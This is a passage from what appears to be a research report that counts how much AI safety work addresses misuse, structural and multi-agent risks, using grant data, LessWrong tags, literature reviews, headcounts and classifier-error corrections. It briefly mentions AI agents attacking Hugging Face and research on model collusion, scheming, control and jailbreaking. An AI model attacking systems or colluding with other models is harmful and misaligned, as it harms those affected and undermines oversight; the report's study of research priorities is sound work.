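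The upper figure may be too high because it may count some money twice. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2023), a directory entry, lists Polaris, a former name of Macroscopic, as the foundation's funder. If Macroscopic's 2025 money paid for the foundation's grants that year, the upper figure should be $30 million, or 5.5%.

The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is about $1.8 billion in total, with far more money from nearly every large funder. It includes $1 billion from Coefficient and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's AI safety priorities include biosecurity and cybersecurity, so part of its money may go to work on misuse. If the partners in the multi-agent call award the full $10 million, that will be less than 0.6% of the forecast total.

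## What do forum posts and their tags show?

Forum posts often contain the research itself, while grant records include few details of the research funded. Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong or on the Alignment Forum, a curated sister site that opened in 2018. Others use the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Much of this writing never appeared in a journal or at a conference, so the counts of conference papers leave it out.

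Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding AI alignment research* that writing on theory and governance tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, while applied work tended to appear on the preprint server arXiv. Counting only papers will therefore miss much of the writing most closely related to structural risk.

### Sorting alignment writing by machine

Kirchner and colleagues collected about 6,000 pieces of writing on alignment, including blog posts, books, newsletter summaries and interview transcripts. They analysed only the two largest sources, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers, because these were consistent enough in format for a computer to process. The EA Forum was not among their sources.

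Their set of papers is not independent of the earlier counts, because they started with Riedel and Deibel's database and added papers from two other bibliographies, including the 2021 donor review. Much of the set was therefore selected under the rule that excluded research without a safety motive.

They then used a language model trained on scientific papers to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects had similar lists. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the first few paragraphs. An algorithm called k-means divided the articles into five groups by placing each article in the group with the closest average, then recalculating the averages and repeating until the groups stopped changing. The researchers chose the number five and acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective. They named the groups afterwards by looking at who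 had written most in each one, and checked the names against the most common words.

| Group | Subject | Articles | Share (arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts for reasoning about present and future AI | 988 | 31% |
| Value alignment | Learning human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | 670 | 21% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% |
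| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reward | 567 | 18% |
| AI governance | How humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI | 383 | 12% |

The groups add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the two sources contain, so the shares are approximate.

None of the five groups is about multi-agent risk or misuse. AI governance is the closest to structural risk, since it covers the political, economic and military sides of AI, but it also covers ethics. Its common words include "project", "researcher" and "field", which suggests it contains a lot of discussion of the alignment field itself. The 12% figure is therefore probably too high for structural risk.

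The lack of a multi-agent group is weak evidence of neglect. If multi-agent work had made up 8% of the articles, its share under the broadest heading in the 2025 Shallow review, there would have been about 230 such articles, far fewer than in the smallest group. Because the algorithm made only five groups, it would probably have spread these articles among them. Many may be in the alignment foundations group, whose five most prolific authors, including Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, all have posts under LessWrong's game theory tag.

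Kirchner and colleagues report that output grew from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Part of that growth reflects the opening of the Alignment Forum in 2018. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the dataset's 2,845 posts. Even if output had jumped to 400 a year in 2018, the total by March 2022, when they collected the posts, would have been about 1,700. Their graph may count articles over periods shorter than a year.

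They also noticed that arXiv papers appeared to drop off sharply after 2019 and suspected that their collection had missed recent work. They trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from other papers that alignment papers cite. Given one of each, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four. They ran it on arXiv's AI section and added 4,621 papers. With these included, arXiv output rose about as fast as the forum's. But a classifier trained on existing alignment papers favours similar work, so it could easily miss a new line of research on conflict between AI systems.

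### Counting by tag

LessWrong users label posts with tags, which are finer categories than Kirchner's five groups. The table gives the totals from LessWrong's tag index on 22 August 2026. Inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system has adopted the goal its developers trained it to pursue, is the point of comparison because it concerns a single system.

| Tag | Posts | Posts for every 100 on inner alignment (arithmetic) |
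| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 1,493 | 345 |
| AI Governance | 1,132 | 261 |
| Inner Alignment | 433 | 100 |
| Game Theory | 431 | 100 |
| Coordination / Cooperation | 387 | 89 |
| Multipolar Scenarios | 34 | 8 |
| AI Misuse | 19 | 4 |
| AI arms race | 17 | 4 |
| Multi-Agent Safety | 8 | 2 |

The forum has about 44 posts on interpretability for every post on multipolar scenarios, and 79 for every post on misuse. The governance tag has more than two and a half times as many posts as the inner alignment tag, so forum users have not ignored institutions. But the governance tag covers much more than structural risk, and could include a post about one company's safety policy.

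These ratios are more reliable than shares because there is no good total to divide by. LessWrong has 20,017 posts under its general AI tag, but the tag covers anything to do with AI. LessWrong's *AI*, a log of posts that received the tag, includes one about ChatGPT's imitations of the poem "Kubla Khan". Dividing the 34 posts on multipolar scenarios by 20,017 would give 0.17%, which is their share of general AI discussion rather than of safety research.

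The game theory total, by contrast, overstates the amount of work on AI. LessWrong's *Game Theory* tag covers posts going back to 2008, on subjects such as prenuptial agreements, cricket and the housing crisis. Of the first 100 titles on its page in April 2025, only four mention AI, alignment or value learning, by this report's count. Another four are chapters of a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Titles miss some relevant posts, such as *The Commitment Races problem*, which is about agents rushing to commit to a course of action before their rivals do. But even if the share of posts about AI were twice what the titles suggest, it would amount to only about 70 of the 431 posts.

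The multipolar tag is missing posts that clearly belong there. LessWrong listed 27 posts under Multipolar Scenarios on 6 May 2026, but not the four chapters, the post on commitment races, or a 2022 post by Eric Drexler on how to use superintelligent systems without letting them collude. These six posts cover conflict and collusion, two of the three types of multi-agent risk that Hammond and colleagues describe. Adding them would raise the tag's total by more than a fifth.

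The 27 posts also include some that are only loosely about several AIs, such as a list of more than 60 possible futures. Most of the 27 scored low in readers' votes, with a median of 20 points. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* scored 287, more than a fifth of the total for all 27 (my calculation). *Why multi-agent safety is important*, whose title states the critics' case most directly, scored 10.

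### How a post gets its tags

The gaps are less surprising given how tagging works. According to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, any user can create a tag, apply it to anyone's post or vote on how relevant a tag is to a post. A post keeps a tag while its votes total more than zero, and votes from users with a higher reputation count for more. The site's staff review new tags and can overrule the voters.

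The staff want tags to help readers find good posts, and they discourage users from applying every tag that might fit. They advise against tagging posts that touch on a subject only in passing and see no need to tag poor ones. They also warn that a tag's meaning can drift because people often apply it without reading its description. A tag count is therefore closer to the number of recommended posts on a subject than to the total number of posts about it.

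A post can also have several tags, so adding up the totals for related tags could count some posts twice. LessWrong's "AI arms race" tag has 17 posts and its "AI Racing" tag has 10, so together they cover between 17 and 27 different posts.

A few people can determine how many posts a small tag has. LessWrong's log of the multipolar tag up to April 2024 has 18 entries. Raymond Arnold, one of the site's developers, made five of them, and in at least seven others the author tagged their own post. The AI tag depends less on individuals, partly because an account called TagWrong, which appears to belong to the site, applies it to many new posts.

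The EA Forum has different tagging customs, so its counts would not be comparable with LessWrong's. In a discussion there, *What norms about tagging should the EA Forum have*, one commenter advised people to be "liberal" with tags and let votes on relevance push weak matches down the list, which is nearly the opposite of LessWrong's advice. The log on the EA Forum's *AI governance* page includes METR's study of how long a task AI systems can complete, which is mainly about capabilities. The forum's closest match to multipolar scenarios is an entry on polarity in international relations, defined by the number of centres of power in the world. That entry would fit a post about rival states but not one about AI agents colluding in a market.

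### Counts by year

The pages for the two small tags give the date of each post, so the posts can be counted by year. The misuse figures come from LessWrong's *AI Misuse* tag as it stood on 22 May 2025, when it had 11 posts.

| Year of post | Multipolar Scenarios | AI Misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 to 2019 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 4 | 0 |
| 2021 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 |
| 2023 | 7 | 6 |
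| 2024 | 6 | 4 |
| 2025 | 4 | 1 (to 22 May) |

The way people apply tags could explain much of why interest in both subjects appears to start late, peak in 2023 and then decline. LessWrong introduced its current tags in 2020, and users had to go back and label older posts. Volunteers eventually tagged every post with a score of at least 25, but a post with one tag may still lack others that fit. For example, no posts from 2016 to 2019 appear under multipolar scenarios, because nobody had given the tag to the Center on Long-Term Risk's chapters or the post on commitment races, which all date from 2019.

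The misuse tag has no posts from before May 2023. Someone appears to have created it on 1 May 2023, the date of its oldest post, and no one seems to have looked for earlier posts to tag. By contrast, Arnold added the multipolar tag around 2022 to five posts published between 2015 and 2021. Without those posts, the multipolar column would also be almost empty before 2022.

Late tagging also makes the counts for recent years too low. A December 2020 post on commitment and credibility between AI systems got the multipolar tag only in April 2024. *Why multi-agent safety is important* came out in June 2022 but was not in the log in April 2024, so someone tagged it after that. Another post was in the log but had disappeared from the list by May 2026. As more posts are tagged, the figures for 2024 and 2025 may still rise, which could shrink or erase the decline since 2023.

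The tag has grown quickly in 2026. It had 26 posts in about September 2025, 27 in early May 2026 and 34 on 22 August. The last increase covers the weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack may have prompted new posts, but users may also have tagged old ones, and the totals do not separate the two.

In *LW Filter Tags*, a member of the site's team described a "real uptick" in AI posts over the previous year and announced that the site would give more prominence to posts on rationality and on understanding the world. If AI posts kept increasing while multipolar posts stayed at four to seven a year, they became a smaller share of AI posts.

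No one appears to have published yearly counts for the larger tags, such as interpretability and governance, but they could be calculated from the forums' data. *New tool for exploring EA Forum and LessWrong* describes a program that uses tag data from both sites to show which tags are most closely related. A researcher could download the date and tags of every post, count each post once if it has any of the relevant tags, and compare each year's count with the total number of AI posts that year. Reading a random sample of those AI posts would show roughly how many concern safety.

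To deal with late tagging, the researcher could count only tags that users applied within, say, a year of publication. Posts from 2021 and 2025 would then have had equal time to collect tags, though posts from before the tagging system would still need separate treatment. The count would also miss posts that no one had tagged correctly. To find those, the researcher would have to search the posts' text for terms such as "collusion" and "commitment race" and read the results.

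## How much work on misuse and structural risks is filed under other names?

Economists, security researchers and scholars of international relations publish much of the work on misuse and structural risks in their own fields, often without mentioning AI safety. Even a perfect search of the forums would find only what people near the safety community wrote. Counts restricted to technical AI safety also leave out nearly all of this work, and the Shallow reviews exclude it by rule.

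In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) drew a line between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems already do to people. They used surveys of both fields to draw up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. The safety list includes "AI arms race", "multipolar dynamics", "AI misuse" and "AI weaponization". The ethics list includes "AI governance", "disinformation", "deepfakes" and "economic displacement". By these lists, a paper about a race between two laboratories belongs to safety, while a paper about regulating that race could belong to ethics. Misuse is also split, with weapons under safety and faked videos under ethics.

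Roytburg and Miller applied lists of safety and ethics keywords to 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a language model to discard papers mainly about other topics. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Searching only for safety keywords would have missed nearly half of them. But they did not sort the papers by risk, so the number about arms races or disinformation could be tiny. They also told the language model to leave out work on traditional cybersecurity threats, and none of the 12 conferences is for economists or scholars of international relations.

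### Wider definitions, mostly of engineering

A wider definition of safety doesn't necessarily include misuse and structural risks. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wanted to show that safety research covers far more than existential risk. On 1 November 2023 they searched two academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following citations from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates.

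| Type of risk | What it covers | Papers | Share of 383 (arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise and outliers | Errors caused by messy or unusual data | 110 | 29% |
| Lack of monitoring | Systems whose workings people can't inspect | 72 | 19% |
| System misspecification | Getting a system's requirements or design wrong | 66 | 17% |
| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals differ from what people want | 57 | 15% |
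| Unsafe exploration | Agents that do damage while learning | 54 | 14% |
| Adversarial attack | Inputs or training data built to fool a system | 49 | 13% |
| Non-stationary distribution | Conditions that change after training | 47 | 12% |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that resist correction or cheat their reward signal | 20 | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers address several risks. Misuse, structural risk and multi-agent risk have no category. The papers on adversarial attacks involve malicious people, but those people attack the AI system rather than use it to harm others. Multi-agent work appears only as a method, in a few papers that train several agents to cooperate.

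The selection rules partly explain this. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dropped papers that did not state a clear need for safe AI, and papers whose results applied only to one narrow field. An economist's paper on AI and unemployment might well pass the search, because economists often call their results "robust", but it would probably be dropped for not stating a clear need for safe AI. A study of phishing emails could be dropped as too narrow. Most of the papers the review adds to the usual picture of AI safety are about reliability engineering, so they raise the total without adding to the count for the three neglected risks.

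The widest count has the same limitation. ETO, a research-mapping project, trained a machine learning model to pick out safety articles from hundreds of millions of scholarly works, using a deliberately broad definition. In 2024 ETO estimated that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022. *Still a drop in the bucket*, its 2025 update, gives about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The number of safety articles a year more than quadrupled over that period, but AI research grew too, and safety's share was still about 2%.

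ETO counts only articles with English titles and abstracts, and it warns that the model sometimes flags articles that have nothing to do with safety. ETO's estimate of the share of safety articles with American authors fell from 40% in its first post to 30% in its second, although the two periods overlap by five years. One new year of articles could hardly cause so large a fall, so ETO probably changed its data or how it assigns countries.

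ETO does not divide the articles by risk. The prominent themes it named in 2024 were data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of inputs unlike the training data. Fairness and gender bias belong to ethics, and the others to engineering. Only data poisoning requires an attacker, who corrupts the data a system learns from, and the AI system is again the target. ETO was looking for large, fast-growing topics, so the 45,000 articles may include smaller groups on weapons or competition between states.

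### What ethics papers and safety papers put first

The most useful comparison for this question comes from the same two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, all retrieved by 9 July 2025. They gathered the two sets in quite different ways. The ethics set includes every paper published by the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (833 papers) and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (942) since both were founded in 2018.

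No peer-reviewed conference was devoted entirely to safety, so the researchers started with their 2025 collection and added papers from 35 laboratories and individuals named in earlier surveys, including the 2024 Shallow review. The 2025 collection had only 383 papers, so most of the 1,780 in the safety set must come from those 35 sources. The safety set therefore misses some of the work that the Shallow review missed. Papers entered the ethics set, by contrast, because a conference had accepted them, whatever the motive for the research.

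One of the two researchers then read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels from a list of specific risks, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety. No one else checked the labels. The most common ethics label was bias in automated decisions (used 843 times), followed by the lack of good ways to measure fairness (319) and systems that encode the wrong values (195). Although the safety set was built from safety groups, its most common label was an ordinary engineering fault, poor modelling choices (282), followed by the risks of deploying robots and other physical systems in the real world (154) and wrongly specified goals or rewards (145).

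The appendix gives the number of times each label was used, so the labels closest to the three neglected risks can be added up. The grouping below is this report's own, and the percentages are shares of all labels, not of papers.

| Risk | Safety list | Ethics list | Both lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 87 (2.5%) | 33 (0.8%) | 120 (1.6%) |
| Multi-agent | 138 (3.9%) | 0 | 138 (1.8%) |
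| Structural | 114 (3.3%) | 185 (4.5%) | 299 (3.9%) |
| All labels | 3,507 | 4,140 | 7,647 |

On the safety side, misuse covers cyberattacks (40 labels), the design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons (21), political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups (20), and malicious deepfakes (6). The multi-agent row covers goal conflicts between agents (66), miscoordination (66) and collusion (6). The structural row is a single label for systemic risks that build up over time. On the ethics side, structural risk covers companies' influence over their own regulation (75), weak global coordination (64), surveillance of workers (22), job loss and wage polarisation (15), and loss of skills (9).

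The ethics papers contain little of the missing work. Adding them to the safety papers cuts the share of labels on misuse by a third and the share on multi-agent risk by more than half, because they increase the total but contribute few or no labels on either risk. Only the share on structural risk rises, from 3.3% to 3.9%. Disinformation and job loss, which Roytburg and Miller put under ethics, account for 8 and 15 of the 4,140 ethics labels. Most research on these two subjects is presumably in economics, political science and communication studies, which neither set covers.

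The figure for structural risk depends heavily on which topics are included. Counting gaps in legal liability (161 labels) and damage to civic debate (127) would raise it from 4.5% to 11.4% for the ethics list, and to 7.7% for both lists together. For misuse, the safety list has 82 labels for jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and 14 for removing the safeguards from models that anyone can download. If these were included, misuse would make up 5.2% of the safety labels.

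The multi-agent figure is harder to compare with earlier ones because a paper can carry several labels. If all 138 labels belong to safety papers, the share of those papers that deal with interacting agents is between 3.7%, if the labels overlap as much as possible, and 7.8%, if they never overlap. Both figures are above the 1.9% in the conference tracker, which gave each paper only one subdomain.

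### Counting people

Governance makes up a much larger share of the field by headcount than by number of papers. One estimate for 2022 counted about 300 full-time workers in technical safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same method gave about 600 and 500 in September 2025, so the non-technical share rose from a quarter to about 45%. Much of what non-technical workers produce, such as briefings, draft rules and campaigns, would not appear in a database of papers.

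The growth was probably slower than it looks. Organisations that already existed in 2022 employ 294 of the 489 people on the 2025 non-technical list (own calculation). Either those organisations roughly tripled in three years or, more likely, the earlier estimate missed some of them. The list also goes well beyond research, including 50 people at the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, and 20 at Pause AI, a campaign group. Organisations listed as doing research have 161 people, although some of the governance groups also do research.

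Readers who worked at the listed organisations found both overcounts and undercounts. One at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge guessed that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of transformative AI. Another, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, counted 18 technical staff where the list had 10, and pointed out that many academics do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation.

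Multi-agent work is also small by this measure. Of the 620 current workers on the technical list, 11 (1.8%) are listed under multi-agent work, eight in Vincent Conitzer's group and three at a company called Softmax. The Center on Long-Term Risk is on the non-technical list with five workers. Including them would bring the total to 16 out of about 1,100, or 1.4%. The Cooperative AI Foundation is on neither list.

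### Policy texts

If policy specialists were covering structural and multi-agent risks, their work might show up in laws and official proposals. Researchers at MIT had a language model rate roughly 1,000 governance documents from the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection against a standard list of AI risks. The documents most often covered security weaknesses in AI systems, failures of governance, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five risks they covered least were multi-agent risks, the centralisation of power, economic and cultural devaluation, environmental harm, and the welfare of AI systems.

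This is evidence about policy texts, and only weak evidence about research. Lawmakers tend to write about harms they already have the legal tools to handle, and a subject can have a large academic literature for years before it appears in a bill. Most of the documents in the collection are American, and many are federal proposals that never became law. MIT also found that the model tended to count a document as covering a risk when it only used the language of governance, which may partly explain why governance failure ranked near the top. Because this bias would tend to raise scores, it makes the low scores for multi-agent risk and centralised power more believable.

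### Does work elsewhere answer the charge?

Some people in the field think work filed under other names counts. Leech gave a similar reason for leaving governance out of the first Shallow review, and one reader of the headcounts replied that social scientists already have a huge literature on governing AI, including on policies to prevent existential catastrophe. On this view, the label on the work is irrelevant as long as someone competent is doing it. If labour economists understand job losses better than alignment researchers do, the safety field can sensibly leave job losses to them.

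The opposing view is that work done elsewhere seldom concerns advanced AI. Riedel and Deibel's rule about motive rested on a similar distinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's findings give this view some support. In their two sets of papers, only safety researchers tried to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence, while ethics papers dealt mainly with harms that had already happened or soon would. A study of how technology companies influence regulators today might not help much if one company could replace most of a government's staff with its own AI systems.

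This objection matters more for some subjects than others. Lobbying, arms control and liability law work in broadly similar ways whatever the technology, so older research on them should carry over fairly well. Research on fraud may carry over until AI systems can run an entire scam without human help. On this evidence, multi-agent risk gets the least from other fields. The ethics list has no label for it, and the Singapore Consensus noted that older techniques for groups of agents had not yet reached the most capable models.

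Work in other fields may not reach the people who could use it. By Roytburg and Miller's measure, 83.1% of collaborations were within either the safety or the ethics community. In the sets of papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. Of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field in some depth or combined the two fields' concerns, only six discussed whether many individually safe systems are safe together.

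The separation between safety and ethics research is real but easy to exaggerate. Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together, which doesn't show whether researchers read each other's work. They report that chains of up to five co-authors link only 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the two labels were assigned at random. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers is lower still, at 15.0%, so ethicists are no better connected to one another than to safety researchers. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched keywords from both the safety and ethics lists.

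These studies show that the two main ethics conferences have not published much uncounted research on misuse or conflict between AI systems, though they have published some on institutions. They don't show whether the same is true of economics, security or international relations, because none of them counted papers in those fields by type of risk. Nor did any of them record how capable the AI systems discussed in each paper were, which is the main point in dispute.

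A researcher could test that directly, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their labelled papers. Fewer than 200 of these are ethics papers on corporate influence, global coordination and work, and the researcher could check whether each paper's argument would still hold if AI systems could do most of the jobs that people do now. Two readers working separately could finish in a few weeks, and a similar sample from economics and security journals would show whether the answer differs there.

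## How far does the answer depend on how research is classified?

Counting research by risk requires a rule for deciding which risk each piece of work addresses. The counts described so far use four different rules.

| Rule | Question for the coder | A count that uses it | Work it tends to misplace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated aim | What do the researchers say they want to prevent? | Riedel and Deibel's database | Useful work by people with other motives |
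| Method | What technique do they use? | The conference tracker | Techniques that serve several risks |
| Harm | What damage could the work reduce? | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's risk labels | Work whose uses are a matter of opinion |
| Venue | Where did the work appear? | The ethics papers in the same study | Work published outside its home field |

### Papers that the rules place differently

Critch's 2016 paper on Löb's theorem counts as logic if research is classified by method, and as multi-agent research if it is classified by the harm it relates to. The donor reviewer read the paper as a warning, so anyone classifying by harm would also have to decide whether describing a danger counts as reducing it.

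*Whose Safety?* contains examples from other subjects. *Rethinking AI Safety* (Becerra Sandoval and Jing, 2025) draws on the history of community road-safety work to argue about what AI safety should include. Its stated aim makes it safety research, but it appeared at an ethics conference. Another paper, from a 2025 language-processing conference, found that alignment training harms speakers of African American English. A coder classifying by method would put it under alignment training, the tracker's second-largest safety subdomain, while one classifying by harm would put it under discrimination, as *Whose Safety?* does.

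Interpretability is the biggest problem for classification because it is the largest subdomain and is relevant to several risks. Researchers can use it to look for hidden aims in a model, to find and delete dangerous knowledge, or to see why a system treats one group worse than another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers used autoencoders, networks that learn a compressed description of data, to study bias, while safety researchers used them to find concepts inside models.

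Unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model, is also classified inconsistently. *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025*, a list by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, puts it under interpretability. *Whose Safety?* groups it with alignment training, and the tracker has no label for it. Someone who regards unlearning as protection against misuse would have to look for it in a different place in each source.

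"Multi-agent" can also refer to either a technique or a risk. Debate uses two copies of a model, but its aim is to supervise one system, so the 2025 taxonomy lists it under scalable oversight. The taxonomy's multi-agent alignment category includes pluralistic alignment, which needs only one AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that safety researchers often describe work on cooperation between people and machines as multi-agent research, counting the humans as agents.

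Recording method and purpose separately avoids some of this confusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) does something similar for 186 claims about the internal workings of models. It codes the method behind each claim separately from the claim itself, so readers can see where the two don't match.

### Rules that exclude a risk in advance

Some definitions of AI safety exclude certain risks, so a count based on them omits research on those risks. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Washington think tank CSET, defines the field as research on "unintended behavior in AI systems". This leaves out most misuse, as does the Shallow review's definition.

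ETO's *How We Define AI Safety Tools*, a codebook for the widest count in this literature, leaves out most structural work. It covers side effects only when they result directly from a deployed system's actions. Its example of an article to exclude is one on how large-scale use of AI might destabilise certain governments. Public policy research is also less likely to qualify, because it mostly tries to change other people's incentives to build safe systems. The codebook includes research on AI systems that coordinate with "humans or other non-AI agents", but does not mention coordination between AI systems. ETO's count of 45,000 articles therefore can't show that researchers neglected structural risk.

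A topic's share of safety research also depends on how broadly the field is defined. *Whose Safety?* compares its labels with those of Roytburg and Miller for papers in both datasets. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety research, it classes 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability and explainability, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics. If 2% of the papers in the narrower field concerned interacting AI systems and none of the other papers did, the topic would make up about 0.5% of the broader field (own calculation).

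### The conference papers, regrouped by risk

The tracker sorts its 2,328 safety papers mainly by technique, but its subdomains can be regrouped by risk. *Whose Safety?* has nearly the same subdomains, so the same regrouping works for its 2,182 papers. The totals and percentages below are calculated from the subdomain counts. Within each risk, every row includes the papers in the row above it.

| What counts | Tracker | *Whose Safety?* |
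| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse: biorisk only | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (0.05%) |
| Misuse: adding dangerous-capability evaluations | 58 (2.5%) | 12 (0.5%) |
| Misuse: adding safeguards, red-teaming and adversarial robustness | 841 (36.1%) | 685 (31.4%) |
| Structural: policy and governance only | 26 (1.1%) | 21 (1.0%) |
| Structural: adding strategy and forecasting | 34 (1.5%) | 27 (1.2%) |
| Structural: adding multi-agent safety | 79 (3.4%) | 46 (2.1%) |
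| Misalignment: scheming, control and model organisms | 48 (2.1%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Misalignment: adding alignment training, scalable oversight, monitoring and agent foundations | 749 (32.2%) | 585 (26.8%) |
| Misalignment: adding interpretability | 1,406 (60.4%) | 1,346 (61.7%) |

The tracker's count of misuse papers ranges from 3, almost none of the field, to 841, more than a third of it, depending on how broad the classification is. Its count of misalignment papers ranges from 48 to 1,406. Comparing a narrow count of one with a broad count of the other can therefore make either topic look much larger.

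The true misuse share probably lies well inside the range from 2.5% to 36%. The low end counts only biorisk, which leaves out hacking and fraud. Besides research on harmful uses of AI, the high end includes research on attacks against AI systems and red-teaming for faults that can occur without an attacker. It also includes dangerous-capability evaluations, which can serve misalignment research too, for instance when they test whether a model could escape its operators' control. Narrowing the range would mean reading the papers.

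The structural share changes little with the grouping, staying between 1.1% and 3.4% in the tracker and between 1.0% and 2.1% in the other count. Counting multi-agent safety as structural is generous, since not every multi-agent risk is structural. However, regrouping can only move papers that the compilers counted as safety research, so it can't account for structural work that they put under ethics or left out.

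The tracker lists 45 papers on multi-agent safety from three conferences, while *Whose Safety?* lists only 19 from ten. The tracker includes 2026, which supplied 43% of its safety papers, so recent growth could explain part of the gap. Differences between the codebooks could also explain it. Both counts relied on DeepSeek language models, so they may share some mistakes.

Published conclusions already depend on how research is grouped. *Whose Safety?* counts 28 papers (1.3%) across four subdomains (control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk) and concludes that safety research rarely addresses the catastrophic risks that motivate it. The same four subdomains have 101 papers (4.3%) in the tracker. Many researchers in alignment training and interpretability would say that they are also trying to prevent catastrophe, and including those two subdomains would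 raise the share from a tiny minority to a majority.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Even with an agreed definition, a language model will mislabel some papers. How far this distorts the estimated share of multi-agent papers depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the proportion of multi-agent papers that the model labels as multi-agent. Specificity is the proportion of all other papers that it does not label as multi-agent.

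Call the true share *p* and the observed share *q*. The model correctly labels *p* × sensitivity of all the papers. It also wrongly labels a fraction (1 − specificity) of the rest, which make up 1 − *p* of the total. So

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

*q* + specificity − 1 = *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and dividing both sides by the last bracket gives

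true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The tracker does not include error rates, so the next table uses assumed rates to correct the observed share of 45 papers out of 2,328 (1.9%).

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share | True multi-agent papers | Wrongly labelled papers among the 45 |
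| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.4% | 56 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.995 | 2.4% | 56 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.2% | 27 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9% | 22 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | below zero | impossible | |

Correcting for a specificity of 0.99 halves the estimate for multi-agent safety. About 2,300 of the papers are not about multi-agent safety, and a 1% error rate among them produces 23 false entries, as many as the real ones the model identifies. The same error rate hardly matters for a large category such as interpretability, where only about 15 of the 657 labeled papers would be false. Interpretability's corrected share would rise from 28% to 34%, because the model missed more papers than it wrongly included.

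The share in the last row of the table is below zero, so the assumed error rates can't be right, because at 2% the false entries alone would exceed 45.

Measured error rates can fail the same check. Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword filter on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. It caught 90.67% of the safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41.3%. Only 11.6% of the papers in their whole pool matched any safety or ethics keyword. Putting these figures into the formula gives a safety share of about −60%, which is impossible. Either the 41.3% measures something else, such as ethics papers that match safety words, or the small test set was unlike the pool. This does not undermine their final count, because they added a second filter to deal with the false positives, but it shows that researchers need to measure error rates on a random sample of the papers they intend to count.

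For a rare category, false positives are also easier to fix than missed papers. Someone could read the abstracts of all 45 multi-agent papers in an afternoon and remove the wrong ones. Finding the missed papers is much harder, because some are among the 53,466 that the tracker did not class as safety research. If one in a thousand of those belonged under multi-agent safety, that would add 53 papers and raise the share to 4.1% (own calculation). The formula can't account for this error when it is applied only to the 2,328 papers classed as safety research.

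### One label or several

The tracker gives each paper one subdomain, so a test of whether two models will secretly collude has to count as either red-teaming or multi-agent safety. In the 2024 Shallow review, at least four of about 20 red-teaming outputs concerned several models at once. If a fifth of the tracker's 286 red-teaming papers also did, giving them a second label would add 57 papers to multi-agent safety and raise its share from 1.9% to 4.4%. Under that assumption, which rests on only four outputs, the single-label rule leaves more than half of the multi-agent work out of that category.

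The answer depends on how papers with several labels are counted. Suppose 10 of 100 papers concern both misuse and multi-agent risk, and no others concern either. Counting each paper in full under both labels gives each risk 10%, and adding these shares gives 20%, although only 10% of the papers address either risk. Counting each paper as half a paper under each label gives 5% each, which adds up correctly but understates the share of papers that address each risk. A careful study would publish both full counts, which show how much work bears on each risk, and split counts, which show how the field divides its effort.

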